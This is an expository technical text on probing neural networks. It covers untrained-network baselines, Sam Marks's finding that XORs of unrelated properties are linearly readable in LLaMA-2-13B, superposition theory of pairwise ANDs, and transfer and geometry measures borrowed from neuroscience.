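Passing the input through a wide nonlinear network can make properties easier to decode even without training, and a raw-input baseline does not account for this. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured the effect in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict parts of speech and a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. When the probe was trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labeled sentences, a randomly initialized LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer tags.

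When the probes were trained on 1% of the labeled sentences, the untrained LSTM did worse than every trained model, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was identifying the neighboring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighboring word, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones. The gap between trained and untrained networks therefore depends on how much data the probe is trained on, and we can miss most of it if we compare them only using all the labeled data.

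Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed trained word vectors into random encoders and trained logistic regression on the outputs for ten sentence tasks. The best random encoders scored on average only 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labeled sentence pairs. They also scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors, which put it at a disadvantage.

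The width of the baseline mattered a lot. In classifying questions by type, pooled 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy, a random projection to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%, and InferSent, also 4,096 wide, gave 90.8%. Training seems to add 9.3 points when InferSent is compared with the narrow baseline, but it adds 2.0 when the baseline is equally wide. Wieting and Kiela, who had chosen wide random encoders with Cover's work in mind, conclude that the baseline should be as wide as the encoder.

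The Othello work shows how much a baseline can change the reading of a result. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and probed it for the state of each square. The lowest error rates across layers were:

| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network | Trained network |
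|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe on the trained network clearly beats always answering "empty", which has an error rate of about 47%, but its advantage over the probe on the untrained network is less impressive. Li and colleagues expected the untrained network to beat a constant guess, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation does not have a simple linear form. This holds only when the pieces are labelled black or white. A linear probe for "my piece or yours" did much better, reaching 99.6% accuracy at the best layer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

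Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37% accuracy for their untrained baseline, about what random guessing among three states would give. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%, and Li and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network reached about 73%. The baseline probe evidently learned almost nothing, perhaps because the fitting procedure did not suit the untrained network's activations. Garg's floor of 0.81 is a much better comparison. The 99.6% is still clearly higher, but by 19 points instead of 65.

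Untrained networks can also produce directions that look meaningful to people. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained such autoencoders on trained and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each sampled direction, a language model wrote an explanation from the texts that most activated that direction, then used the explanation to judge which tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomized versions. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

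In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomized models most continued to respond to one token or a few. A random transformer mostly preserves which token it received, which is enough to make many directions easy to explain.

### How the choice of baseline changes the gap

Heap and colleagues compared several ways of removing what a network has learned, including using Pythia's saved weights from before training and replacing each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They tried the noise both with and without replacing the token embeddings. The noise-filled networks resembled the trained network more closely than the one saved before training did, and Heap and colleagues suggest that this is due to the size of the weights. If the initial weights are small, each layer changes its input only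 a little and produces few of the nonlinear combinations that a probe could use, so a freshly initialized network can be too weak a baseline.

Shuffling the entries of each trained matrix, as in an experiment on LLaMA-2, preserves more of the weight distribution than using Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. It keeps every value, including the few very large ones that the noise would lack, and destroys only their arrangement.

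If the untrained network keeps the trained embeddings, the gap between its probe accuracy and the trained network's measures only what training added in the layers above the embeddings, so it underestimates what training added altogether. Trained embeddings already give "excellent" and "superb" similar vectors, so what a sentiment probe learns about one word carries over to the other. With random embeddings the two vectors are unrelated, and the probe has to learn about each word from its own labeled examples.

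Regularization can bias the comparison even when the networks are well matched. If one network's activations are ten times smaller, its probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ becomes a hundred times larger. In the earlier ridge example, a layer of width 4,096 had about 3,730 effective weights at $\lambda = 0.001$. Dividing its activations by ten leaves about 450, although the arrangement of the points has not changed. Tuning the penalty separately for each network avoids this bias. A very weak penalty combined with a large data set may instead favor the random network, because the probe can then use nonlinear functions that the network produces only with tiny variance.

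As with shuffled labels, the baseline needs the same choice of layers as the trained network, and it should cover several random initializations.

### What a gap shows

If the comparison is fair, a gap means that training made the property easier to read for this kind of probe with this amount of data. A missing gap is harder to interpret. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, about 100 random units were enough, and wider networks showed no gap even though training had thoroughly rearranged their activations. An untrained network can also have real linear encodings. A transformer adds each token's embedding to the activations at that token's position, so the current token's identity has a fixed direction before any training, and a probe for it would show no gap.

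A gap between the trained and untrained networks also doesn't establish that the property has its own direction. It supports only one of the three readings of the linear representation hypothesis that Lee and colleagues adopt from Park and colleagues, namely that a linear probe can measure the property. Training might have produced the toy layer in which a favorable review shifts the activations one way in English and another way in French. A probe on that layer would easily beat an untrained baseline.

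Training can even make a property readable by strengthening other properties. In the XOR example, the random unit was $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8a - 0.5b + 0.2)$. If the two variables reach it as $0.1a$ and $0.1b$ before training, the unit is active for all four combinations, so its output is a linear function of $a$ and $b$. If the combinations are equally common, a linear readout of XOR from $a$, $b$ and $u$ then has an $R^2$ of 0. If training amplifies $a$ and $b$ tenfold, because the network uses each of them, and leaves the unit unchanged, the unit switches off when only $b$ is true. Its output now contains some of the product $ab$, and the $R^2$ for XOR rises to 1. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is as large as it can be, even though the network has learned only about $a$ and $b$.

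## Readable XORs of unrelated features in language models

In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes on a large language model could detect, almost without error, whether exactly one of two unrelated properties was true of a text. The model had no evident use for these XORs, and Marks had expected the probes to fail.

### The disagreement between Shah and Marks

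The experiment grew out of a discussion of contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "true" and the other in "false". It subtracts each group's average activation so a probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to give the two texts confident scores that add up to 1. When researchers at Google DeepMind added "banana" or "shed" at random to the questions, the probe learned to detect the added word instead of the truth.

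Both texts for a question contain the same added word, so a plain banana detector would give them equal scores. A probe that gives them opposite scores and still reveals the word has to compute the XOR of "contains banana" and "ends in true". Marks doubted that a linear probe could do this. Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that the XOR is already linearly readable from the model's activations. Subtracting the group averages doesn't remove the XOR, because half of the texts in each group contain "banana". The XOR is therefore true for half of each group, and its average is the same in both.

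Shah suggested that such XORs might be useful to the model. If $a$, $b$ and their XOR are all linearly readable, so is every yes-or-no function of $a$ and $b$. Shah guessed that this pattern was common but didn't claim it held for every pair of properties. Marks tested the stronger claim that whenever two properties are linearly readable, so is their XOR.

Marks had two reasons to think this claim was false. First, if it were true, a probe for one property could pick up part of that property's XOR with another and then fail when the other property changed, but probes often transfer reasonably well. Second, the claim seemed to require the model to make far too many XORs readable. If the XOR of any two readable properties is readable, so is the XOR of that result with a third property, and so on. For $N$ properties, there are $2^N - N - 1$ XORs of two or more, which is over a million for $N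 = 20$.

### The experiment with "Alice", "Bob" and "not"

Marks used about 1,500 statements on the locations of cities, together with their negations. Half of these pairs began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes read layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B (width 5,120) at the final period. Each statement had three properties: whether its prefix was "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

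| Statement | Alice | Not | Alice or not | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | no | no |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | yes | no |

Marks trained the probes on 80% of the statements, tested them on the rest, and found near-perfect accuracy for the XORs. The result also held when the names came at the end of the statement, and when the texts were random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". When Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the unnegated statements, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

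The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is the most informative case because it has no natural meaning. The XOR of "not" and truth, by contrast, is true exactly when the city lies in the country that the statement names, which a model that judges such statements would plausibly compute anyway.

A probe with 5,120 weights and an offset can separate 2,400 training statements in general position under any labeling, so only its accuracy on the test statements is evidence. On 600 test statements, a probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

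Some of the control probes, which Marks trained on a scrambled version of the model, scored well below 50%, although a useless probe should score about 50%. This happened because Marks split a balanced data set in a way that made the test labels depend on the training labels. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false, and eight of the ten go into the training set. If the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true, but the two left for testing are both false. A probe that always followed the majority among the training statements, and guessed when they were tied, would be right on only 28% of the test statements about India on average.

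This flaw can't explain the success on the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A statement and its negation share a prefix but differ in "not", so they have opposite values of this XOR. A probe that memorized a city from the statement would therefore misclassify its negation.

Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B generated. Each passage continued with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The accuracies far below 50% disappeared, which supports the explanation of the flaw. The rerun is a weaker test of the XORs, since the probes did badly even on "true" versus "false", perhaps because they read the activations one word later. Training accuracy remained uninformative because 10,000 examples is still slightly below the separating capacity of about 10,240.

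### Why 75% is the baseline

The right baseline for these XORs is 75% accuracy, not 50%. As the table shows, "Alice or not" agrees with "exactly one" in three of the four combinations, so a probe that computes only "or" gets the XOR right 75% of the time if the combinations are equally common. "Or" is linearly readable whenever each property has its own clear direction.

If both properties have linear encodings, 75% is also the maximum. Suppose each property adds a fixed vector to the activations, and the rest of the activations varies independently of both. A probe's score is then

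$$s = \alpha a + \beta b + n,$$

where $n$ is noise with cumulative distribution $F$. With a threshold $t$, the accuracy on XOR is

$$\tfrac14\big[F(t) + (1 - F(t-\alpha)) + (1 - F(t-\beta)) + F(t-\alpha-\beta)\big].$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, $F(t-\alpha-\beta)$ is at most $F(t-\beta)$, so the last two terms add up to at most 1. The first two are at most 1 each, so the accuracy is at most 3/4. The same argument works for negative $\alpha$ if we pair the terms differently.

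Near-perfect accuracy on the XOR therefore shows that the effect of "Alice" on the activations depends on whether the statement contains "not", so, strictly speaking, "Alice" has no linear encoding. The part of the effect that varies may be tiny compared with the part that stays fixed, because a probe can magnify a small but consistent difference. A probe for "Alice" would be close to perfect with or without this dependence.

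In a partial replication of Marks's result, another researcher used a different model and put "Alice" or "Bob" before 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes detected the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer. That matches the 75% baseline, so separate encodings of name and sentiment alone could have produced it, and it isn't clear evidence of a weaker version of Marks's result. However, if a probe detects the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, separate encodings can produce at most 70%, so 75% might reflect a trace of the XOR. The researcher had low confidence in the result, but it is a reason to doubt that near-perfect XORs are universal.

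### What could put the XOR there

A single unit can supply the product of two variables, and the outputs of random units usually contain some of that product, so the XOR might be readable by chance in any wide nonlinear network. Marks tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of the model. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still has the same embedding every time it occurs. But their accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" did not exceed 75%, and they could not detect truth at all.

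This is good evidence that an arbitrary network with LLaMA's architecture and similar weights doesn't make the XOR easy to read. But the XOR in the trained model could still be a chance by-product of nonlinear layers acting on learned features. A unit's output contains the product of two variables only if they are strong enough to switch the unit on and off, and "Alice" and "not" may account for much more of the variation at the final period in the trained model than in the shuffled one. With 2,400 training statements, the probe could also have missed a weak XOR signal.

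A commenter's simulation shows how much the chance explanation depends on the other inputs. The commenter passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The XOR of two inputs was readable when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when all inputs were independent. This is because independent inputs form far more pairs. With 1,000 independent inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so linear probes on 1,000 activations can predict their XORs with an average $R^2$ of at most 0.002. With 20 copies of 50 inputs there are only 1,225 distinct pairs, and the limit rises to 0.82. Language models often store information redundantly, though the commenter doubted that they do so as much as the simulation required.

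Another proposal is that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, have a limited amount of attention to distribute. Suppose a head gives the prefix one ninth of its attention in a statement without "not" and one tenth in a statement with it. If the head writes a vector $v$ for "Alice" and nothing for "Bob", then "Alice" adds $v/9$ without "not" and $v/10$ with it.

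One such head isn't enough to make the XOR readable. The activations for the four combinations of "Alice" and "not" still lie in one plane, at the corners of a quadrilateral. Opposite corners have the same XOR, so no line separates the two values. Suppose a second head gives "Alice" one ninth of its attention whether or not "not" is present, and writes it in a different direction. Subtracting the first head's contribution from the second's leaves $ab/90$. A probe can multiply this by 90 to recover the product, and with it the XOR.

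Marks preferred a related explanation, in which the model computes many other features because they are useful, and some of them happen to correlate with a combination of $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is "the first name is Michael" and $b$ is "the last name is Jordan", then "$a$ and $b$" is an obviously useful feature. Combining "Alice" and "not" has no such obvious use, but a probe could still add up many weak correlations. Suppose the XOR shifts each of 4,000 independent noisy dimensions by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any single dimension would predict the XOR only slightly better than chance, but the best weighted sum would be right 99.9% of the time. This explanation is compatible with the shuffled control, because shuffling destroys the useful features. Marks was still uneasy about it, since it requires either many features with the right correlations or a few with very little noise.

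Shah's explanation from usefulness works better for some XORs than for others. Combining a property with "not" is part of understanding negation, so a model might learn to do this for many properties, including ones where it isn't useful. It is harder to see how the XOR of "true" and "banana" would be useful. One reply was that early layers have no information about which functions later layers will use, so they may compute many in advance, most of which go unused. If so, models trained to be sparse or to copy a larger model with fewer resources should have fewer useless XORs, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

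The XOR was less salient than the properties it combines, but this doesn't decide between the explanations. Marks plotted the activations along their principal components and found "not" along the first and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A by-product should have lower salience, and Shah pointed out that the usefulness explanation predicts this too, because a model would devote fewer resources to a less useful feature. The XOR's low salience helps explain why probes for the original properties usually work. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

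### Pairwise ANDs from a random layer

Later theoretical work on superposition makes the chance explanation more plausible than the shuffled control suggests. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among $m$ yes-or-no inputs, assuming that at most $s$ inputs are true at once and that $s$ is much smaller than $m$.

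They require more than separability. For each pair there must be a readout $r$, possibly with an offset, such that

$$|r \cdot h(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every allowed input $x$, where $f(x)$ is the AND. Separable classes can have an arbitrarily small gap between them, and Hänni and colleagues prove that a further layer may then be unable to combine two such features. Readouts with a small $\varepsilon$ don't have this problem, though they still don't amount to linear encodings.

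The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs uses one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two inputs in its subset are true. To read the AND of two inputs, they average the neurons connected to both. Other true inputs cause errors, but these mostly average out. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs.

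They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable with high probability, if the weights are independent and normally distributed and the biases are zero. The readout gives a neuron the weight $+\eta$ if its weights for $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and $-\eta$ if they have opposite signs. When $a$ or $b$ is false, the two groups of neurons have the same average output, so they cancel. When both are true, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the inputs to that group vary more widely and its average output after the ReLU is higher. $\eta$ is chosen to scale this difference to 1.

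If $a$ and $b$ are the only inputs that can be true, the readout's typical error works out to about $3/\sqrt d$ when one of them is true and $4/\sqrt d$ when both are. At $d = 4096$ that is 0.05 to 0.07. Adding inputs that stay false doesn't increase the error, but if ten inputs are true at once, it rises to about 0.4, which is too large to tell 0 from 1 reliably. A fitted readout could do better.

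This result is consistent with the bound from counting parities, which assumes that each input is true half the time. If exactly two of 1,000 inputs are true, a given AND is true in about one case in 500,000, so its standard deviation is about 0.0014. An error of 0.05 is small compared with the difference between 0 and 1, but far too large for a good $R^2$. In a probing data set, all four combinations of the two chosen properties are common, so the same readout explains most of the variance of their AND.

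If two features and their AND can be read linearly, so can their XOR, because it equals $a + b - 2ab$. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier version of part of this work, gives this formula as an answer to Marks. If the readouts for $a$, $b$ and their AND each have an error below $\varepsilon$, the XOR's error is below $4\varepsilon$. In the discussion of that version, its authors described training networks to compute either all pairwise ANDs or all pairwise XORs, then replacing the first layer with frozen random weights and training only the readout. With 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as before, but they called the evidence weak because they had no clear standard yet for an acceptable error.

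Hänni and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain why Marks's XORs are readable even if the model doesn't use them. The shuffled control appears to contradict this, since a random layer should make the XOR readable, but it was not readable in the shuffled model. However, the theorem assumes that a few variables are already clearly represented, and layers of shuffled weights may not preserve "Alice" and "not" clearly enough. Training could produce those clear representations, and later layers could then make their XORs readable by accident.

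### Networks trained to compute ANDs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the AND problem, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs true at once. In the learned solution every neuron responds to every input, and its weights take only two values, for example 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs there are therefore four classes of neuron: A has the positive weight for both, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05, and leaving aside the other inputs, their outputs are:

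| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND is $4(A + C - B1 - B2)$. Since the four columns are linearly independent, other weights give any other function of the two inputs, including

$$\mathrm{XOR} = \tfrac{20}{3}B1 + \tfrac{20}{3}B2 - \tfrac{40}{3}C.$$

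A network trained only to compute ANDs therefore also makes XORs readable. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of readouts, and the learned weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. When ten or more inputs were true at once, training began to fail, and some networks only added the two inputs. This fits Newgas's estimate that the variance of the error grows like $s^2/d$.

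The XOR needs larger readout weights than either input does. Reading the first input takes $4A + \tfrac83 B1 - 4B2 - \tfrac83 C$, whose coefficients sum to half as much in absolute value as the XOR's. A penalty on squared weights widens the gap. In Newgas's example, about 56% of neurons are in class A and only 6% in class C, so the XOR's large weight on C has to be spread over few neurons, and its penalty is about 12 times the input's. If both fit the training data equally well, a penalized probe will therefore favor the input.

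*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas's forum version of the work, extends the argument to unrelated properties. If a network must compute ANDs within each of two unrelated groups of inputs, it may use all its neurons for both, because averaging over more neurons reduces the error. XORs between the groups then become readable even though the task doesn't require them. Newgas says there is indirect evidence for such circuits in real language models but no solid example.

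### How many XORs a layer can hold

Marks's worry about exponentially many XORs applies only if the model computes XORs of any number of properties. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies how large a network must be to compute many ANDs in parallel. As Newgas summarizes the result, a network can compute $m'$ pairwise ANDs with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, while storing $m'$ features can take as few as $\log m'$. A layer can therefore store far more features than it can compute.

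*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions for networks of width $d$. Hänni and colleagues' construction passes features on through approximate linear readouts and can emulate circuits about $d^{3/2}$ wide. The other applies a threshold after each stage and reaches nearly $d^2$. At LLaMA-2-13B's width of 5,120, these limits are about 370,000 and 26 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is enough for the pairwise XORs of hundreds or thousands of properties, but 25 properties have 33 million XORs of all sizes, which exceeds both limits.

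The logarithmic factors matter at this scale. Hänni and colleagues' designed layer has $m$ inputs and $d$ neurons, and connects each neuron to each input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, that probability is about 0.75, so a layer meant to be sparse connects most neurons to most inputs. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula gives 2.12, which is too large to be a probability.

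Shah had already suggested that XORs of more properties would be less readable, because they either arise by accident less often or are less useful. Newgas likewise notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs to a function. A probe on a narrow data set could still find an XOR of several properties, because few other variables take up the layer's dimensions there.

Marks's control shuffled the whole model. A more selective version could test whether the XORs are an accident of nonlinear layers acting on learned features. A researcher could keep the trained layers up to the point where "Alice" and "not" are readable but accuracy on their XOR is still 75%, then pass those activations through a random layer. If accuracy on the XOR rose as it does in the trained model, that model's next layer would not need to have learned anything about the combination to produce the rise.

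## Why transfer to a new condition tests for a fixed direction

A readable XOR can interfere with a probe for one of the properties it combines. Suppose we train a sentiment probe only on English reviews. An English review is favorable exactly when the XOR of "favorable" and "French" is true, so the training labels fit sentiment and the XOR equally well. On French reviews the two always disagree, so the probe's accuracy on sentiment and its accuracy on the XOR add up to 100%. Testing the probe on French reviews therefore shows which of the two it mainly predicts, which held-out English reviews cannot show.

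### How an XOR component affects a probe

Code two yes-or-no properties as $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1, so that the product $ab$ stands for their XOR. Suppose the activations are

$$h = s_a\,a\,v_a + s_b\,b\,v_b + s_x\,ab\,v_x + \text{noise},$$

where $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_x$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the numbers $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_x$ are saliences, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Changing $a$ from −1 to 1 moves the activations by $2(s_a v_a + s_x v_x)$ where $b = 1$, and by $2(s_a v_a - s_x v_x)$ where $b = -1$. The effect of $a$ is therefore the same in both conditions only if $s_x = 0$.

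A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of each class, uses the difference between the two averages as its weights, and puts its threshold midway. With noise of this kind, no linear probe does better. If all the training examples have $b = 1$, the weights are proportional to

$$w = s_a v_a + s_x v_x .$$

Leaving out the noise, the score $w \cdot h$ is $a(s_a^2 + s_x^2)$ where $b = 1$ and $a(s_a^2 - s_x^2)$ where $b = -1$. The noise in the score has standard deviation $\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_x^2}$ in both conditions, so the two accuracies are

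$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_x^2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_a^2 - s_x^2}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_x^2}}\right).$$

With $s_a = 2$ and $s_x = 1$, accuracy falls from 98.7% in the training condition to 91.0% in the other. It falls to 50% if the two saliences are equal, and below 50% if the XOR is more salient. With $s_x = 0$, the probe is 97.7% accurate in both conditions. A probe trained on equal numbers of examples with $b = 1$ and $b = -1$ is also 97.7% accurate in both, because the XOR component cancels out of the class averages. With $s_x = 1$, training on one condition instead raises accuracy there by one percentage point but lowers it by almost seven in the other.

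Transfer fails here even though $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated in training, as they must be when $b$ never varies. The product $ab$ is still perfectly correlated with $a$. Balancing the classes for an unwanted property removes a correlation with that property, but a property that is constant in the training data is already balanced. The researcher has to let $b$ vary to remove the XOR component.

A linear probe may still use the XOR despite its low salience in LLaMA-2-13B. The best linear probe weights each direction by its signal relative to its noise, and a direction with a weak signal may also have little noise. Suppose $s_a = 2$ with noise of 1 along $v_a$, and $s_x = 0.5$ with noise of 0.25 along $v_x$. The best probe for $b = 1$ is then 99.8% accurate in that condition and exactly at chance when $b = -1$. A difference-of-means probe, which doesn't account for noise, is 98.3% accurate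 when $b = 1$ and 96.9% accurate when $b = -1$. The probe with the higher held-out accuracy therefore transfers much worse. A penalty on large weights should help, because reading a direction with a weak signal requires large weights.

A good transfer score does not require $s_x$ to be zero either. With $s_a = 2$ and $s_x = 1$ as before, but half as much noise in every direction, accuracy in the new condition is 99.6%, even though a fifth of the squared length of $a$'s effect reverses when $b$ changes. When the noise is low, good transfer therefore shows that the fixed part of the effect is larger than the part that depends on the condition, which is less than a linear encoding requires.

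### Squares and tetrahedra

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses the example of triangles and circles that are either red or blue. The two properties, shape and color, give four conditions, and the average activations in those conditions are four points. If both properties have fixed directions and are equally salient, the points are the corners of a square. A decoder that learned to tell triangles from circles using only red stimuli then also works on blue ones.

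If the XOR is as salient as the two properties, the points are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, up to scale. These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate them under any of the 16 labelings. But the tetrahedron's opposite edges are perpendicular, so the direction from circle to triangle among red stimuli carries no information about shape among blue ones. A smaller XOR component lifts the corners of the square slightly out of their plane. In the table, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the total signal variance, $s_a^2 + s_b^2 + s_x^2$, is always 9.

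| Geometry | $s_a$, $s_b$, $s_x$ | Accuracy on $a$, trained on both values of $b$ | Accuracy on $a$, trained on $b=1$, tested on $b=-1$ | Accuracy on the XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.12, 2.12, 0 | 98.3% | 98.3% | at most 75% |
| Distorted square | 2, 2, 1 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| Tetrahedron | 1.73, 1.73, 1.73 | 95.8% | 50% | 95.8% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy hardly differs between the three geometries, whereas transfer ranges from nearly perfect to chance.

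If the average activations for four conditions are independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, they form a nearly regular tetrahedron. All six distances between them are nearly equal, and the cosine between two differences that share no point is typically about 0.016. Every grouping of the conditions is then linearly separable, but a classifier trained on one pair of conditions transfers to the other pair only by luck. Consistent transfer across many conditions is therefore better evidence of a fixed direction than held-out accuracy, because it is improbable without at least a shared component, while success on held-out examples is probable either way.

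### Three measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem because a linear decoder can often read almost any variable from recordings of many neurons. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used three measures to tell the geometries apart. On each trial, one of two monkeys saw one of four images and then had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, and the correct response to every image reversed. The context is the set of rules in force, which can't be determined from a single image. Context, reward and response define eight conditions.

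There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these groupings correspond to context, reward and response, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. Despite its name, shattering dimensionality is an accuracy, the average that a linear decoder reaches on held-out data across all 35 groupings. A high value means that a weighted sum of the recorded activity can separate the conditions in many different ways, so it measures how easily a linear decoder can succeed on that activity. Rigotti and colleagues used a similar measure on monkey prefrontal cortex in 2013.

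Cross-condition generalization performance measures transfer to new conditions. For a given grouping, Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining condition from each. They averaged the accuracy over all $4 \times 4 = 16$ ways to choose the two test conditions. Ordinary cross-validation instead puts some trials from every condition in both the training and test sets.

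The parallelism score needs no decoder. It pairs each condition in one group with a condition in the other and takes the direction from one average to the other. If $m_i^{+}$ and $m_i^{-}$ are the averages of the $i$-th pair, the directions and the score are

$$u_i = \frac{m_i^{+} - m_{i}^{-}}{\lVert m_i^{+} - m_{i}^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_{\text{pairings}} \; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j .$$

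The sum covers the six pairs of directions, and the maximum covers the 24 ways of pairing up the conditions. Taking the maximum avoids assuming in advance which conditions belong together.

In the model with two properties, pairing the conditions that share a value of $b$ gives the cosine

$$\cos\theta = \frac{s_a^2 - s_x^2}{s_a^2 + s_x^2},$$

which is 1 for the square, 0.6 for the distorted square in the table and 0 for the tetrahedron. The formula for accuracy in the new condition then becomes $\Phi(z\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the accuracy in the training condition. This simple relation between parallelism and transfer depends on the model's perpendicular directions and even noise.

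### What counts as chance

A single successful transfer can be luck. Suppose the condition averages are random points in a high-dimensional space and the noise around them is negligible. A difference-of-means probe trained on one pair of conditions then puts all the sentences from each condition in another pair on one side of its threshold. Both conditions land on the correct side about one time in five. If the researcher scores the probe by AUROC, which ignores the threshold, a perfect result happens half the time. The number of conditions limits how much the test can show, so testing on thousands of sentences from the same two conditions doesn't help.

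Shuffling the labels of individual trials is the wrong control for transfer because it removes all information about the conditions, so beating it shows only that some information is present. Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a geometric random model, in which variables remain decodable but no grouping has a shared direction. They moved each condition's average to a random location and rescaled all the averages to keep the total variance between conditions the same. For each condition separately, they kept the cloud of noise but swapped its neuron axes at random. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of transfer scores around 0.5, and they counted a variable as "abstract" only if its score fell well outside that distribution. For each measure, they used whichever control gave the wider range of chance results, which was a shuffle for decoding accuracy and the parallelism score.

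### Results in monkeys and a digit classifier

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before a new image appeared, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75, and a decoder could read most of the 35 groupings. Very few of these groupings transferred to conditions the decoder had not been trained on. The previous trial's context and reward transferred in all three areas. The previous response transferred in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, even though a decoder trained on all conditions could read it there.

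The sharpest contrast in transfer was for context, between two cases that ordinary decoding could not distinguish because its accuracy was about 90% in both. Transfer was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, but about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared.

The variables that transferred still didn't have perfectly fixed directions. Bernardi and colleagues simulated activity in which context, reward and response each add a fixed vector, so the average activity for the eight conditions forms the corners of a box. They chose the side lengths to match the measured transfer scores. In all three brain areas, measured shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of 100 such simulations. The recorded geometry was closer to a distorted box, which has both high transfer and high shattering dimensionality.

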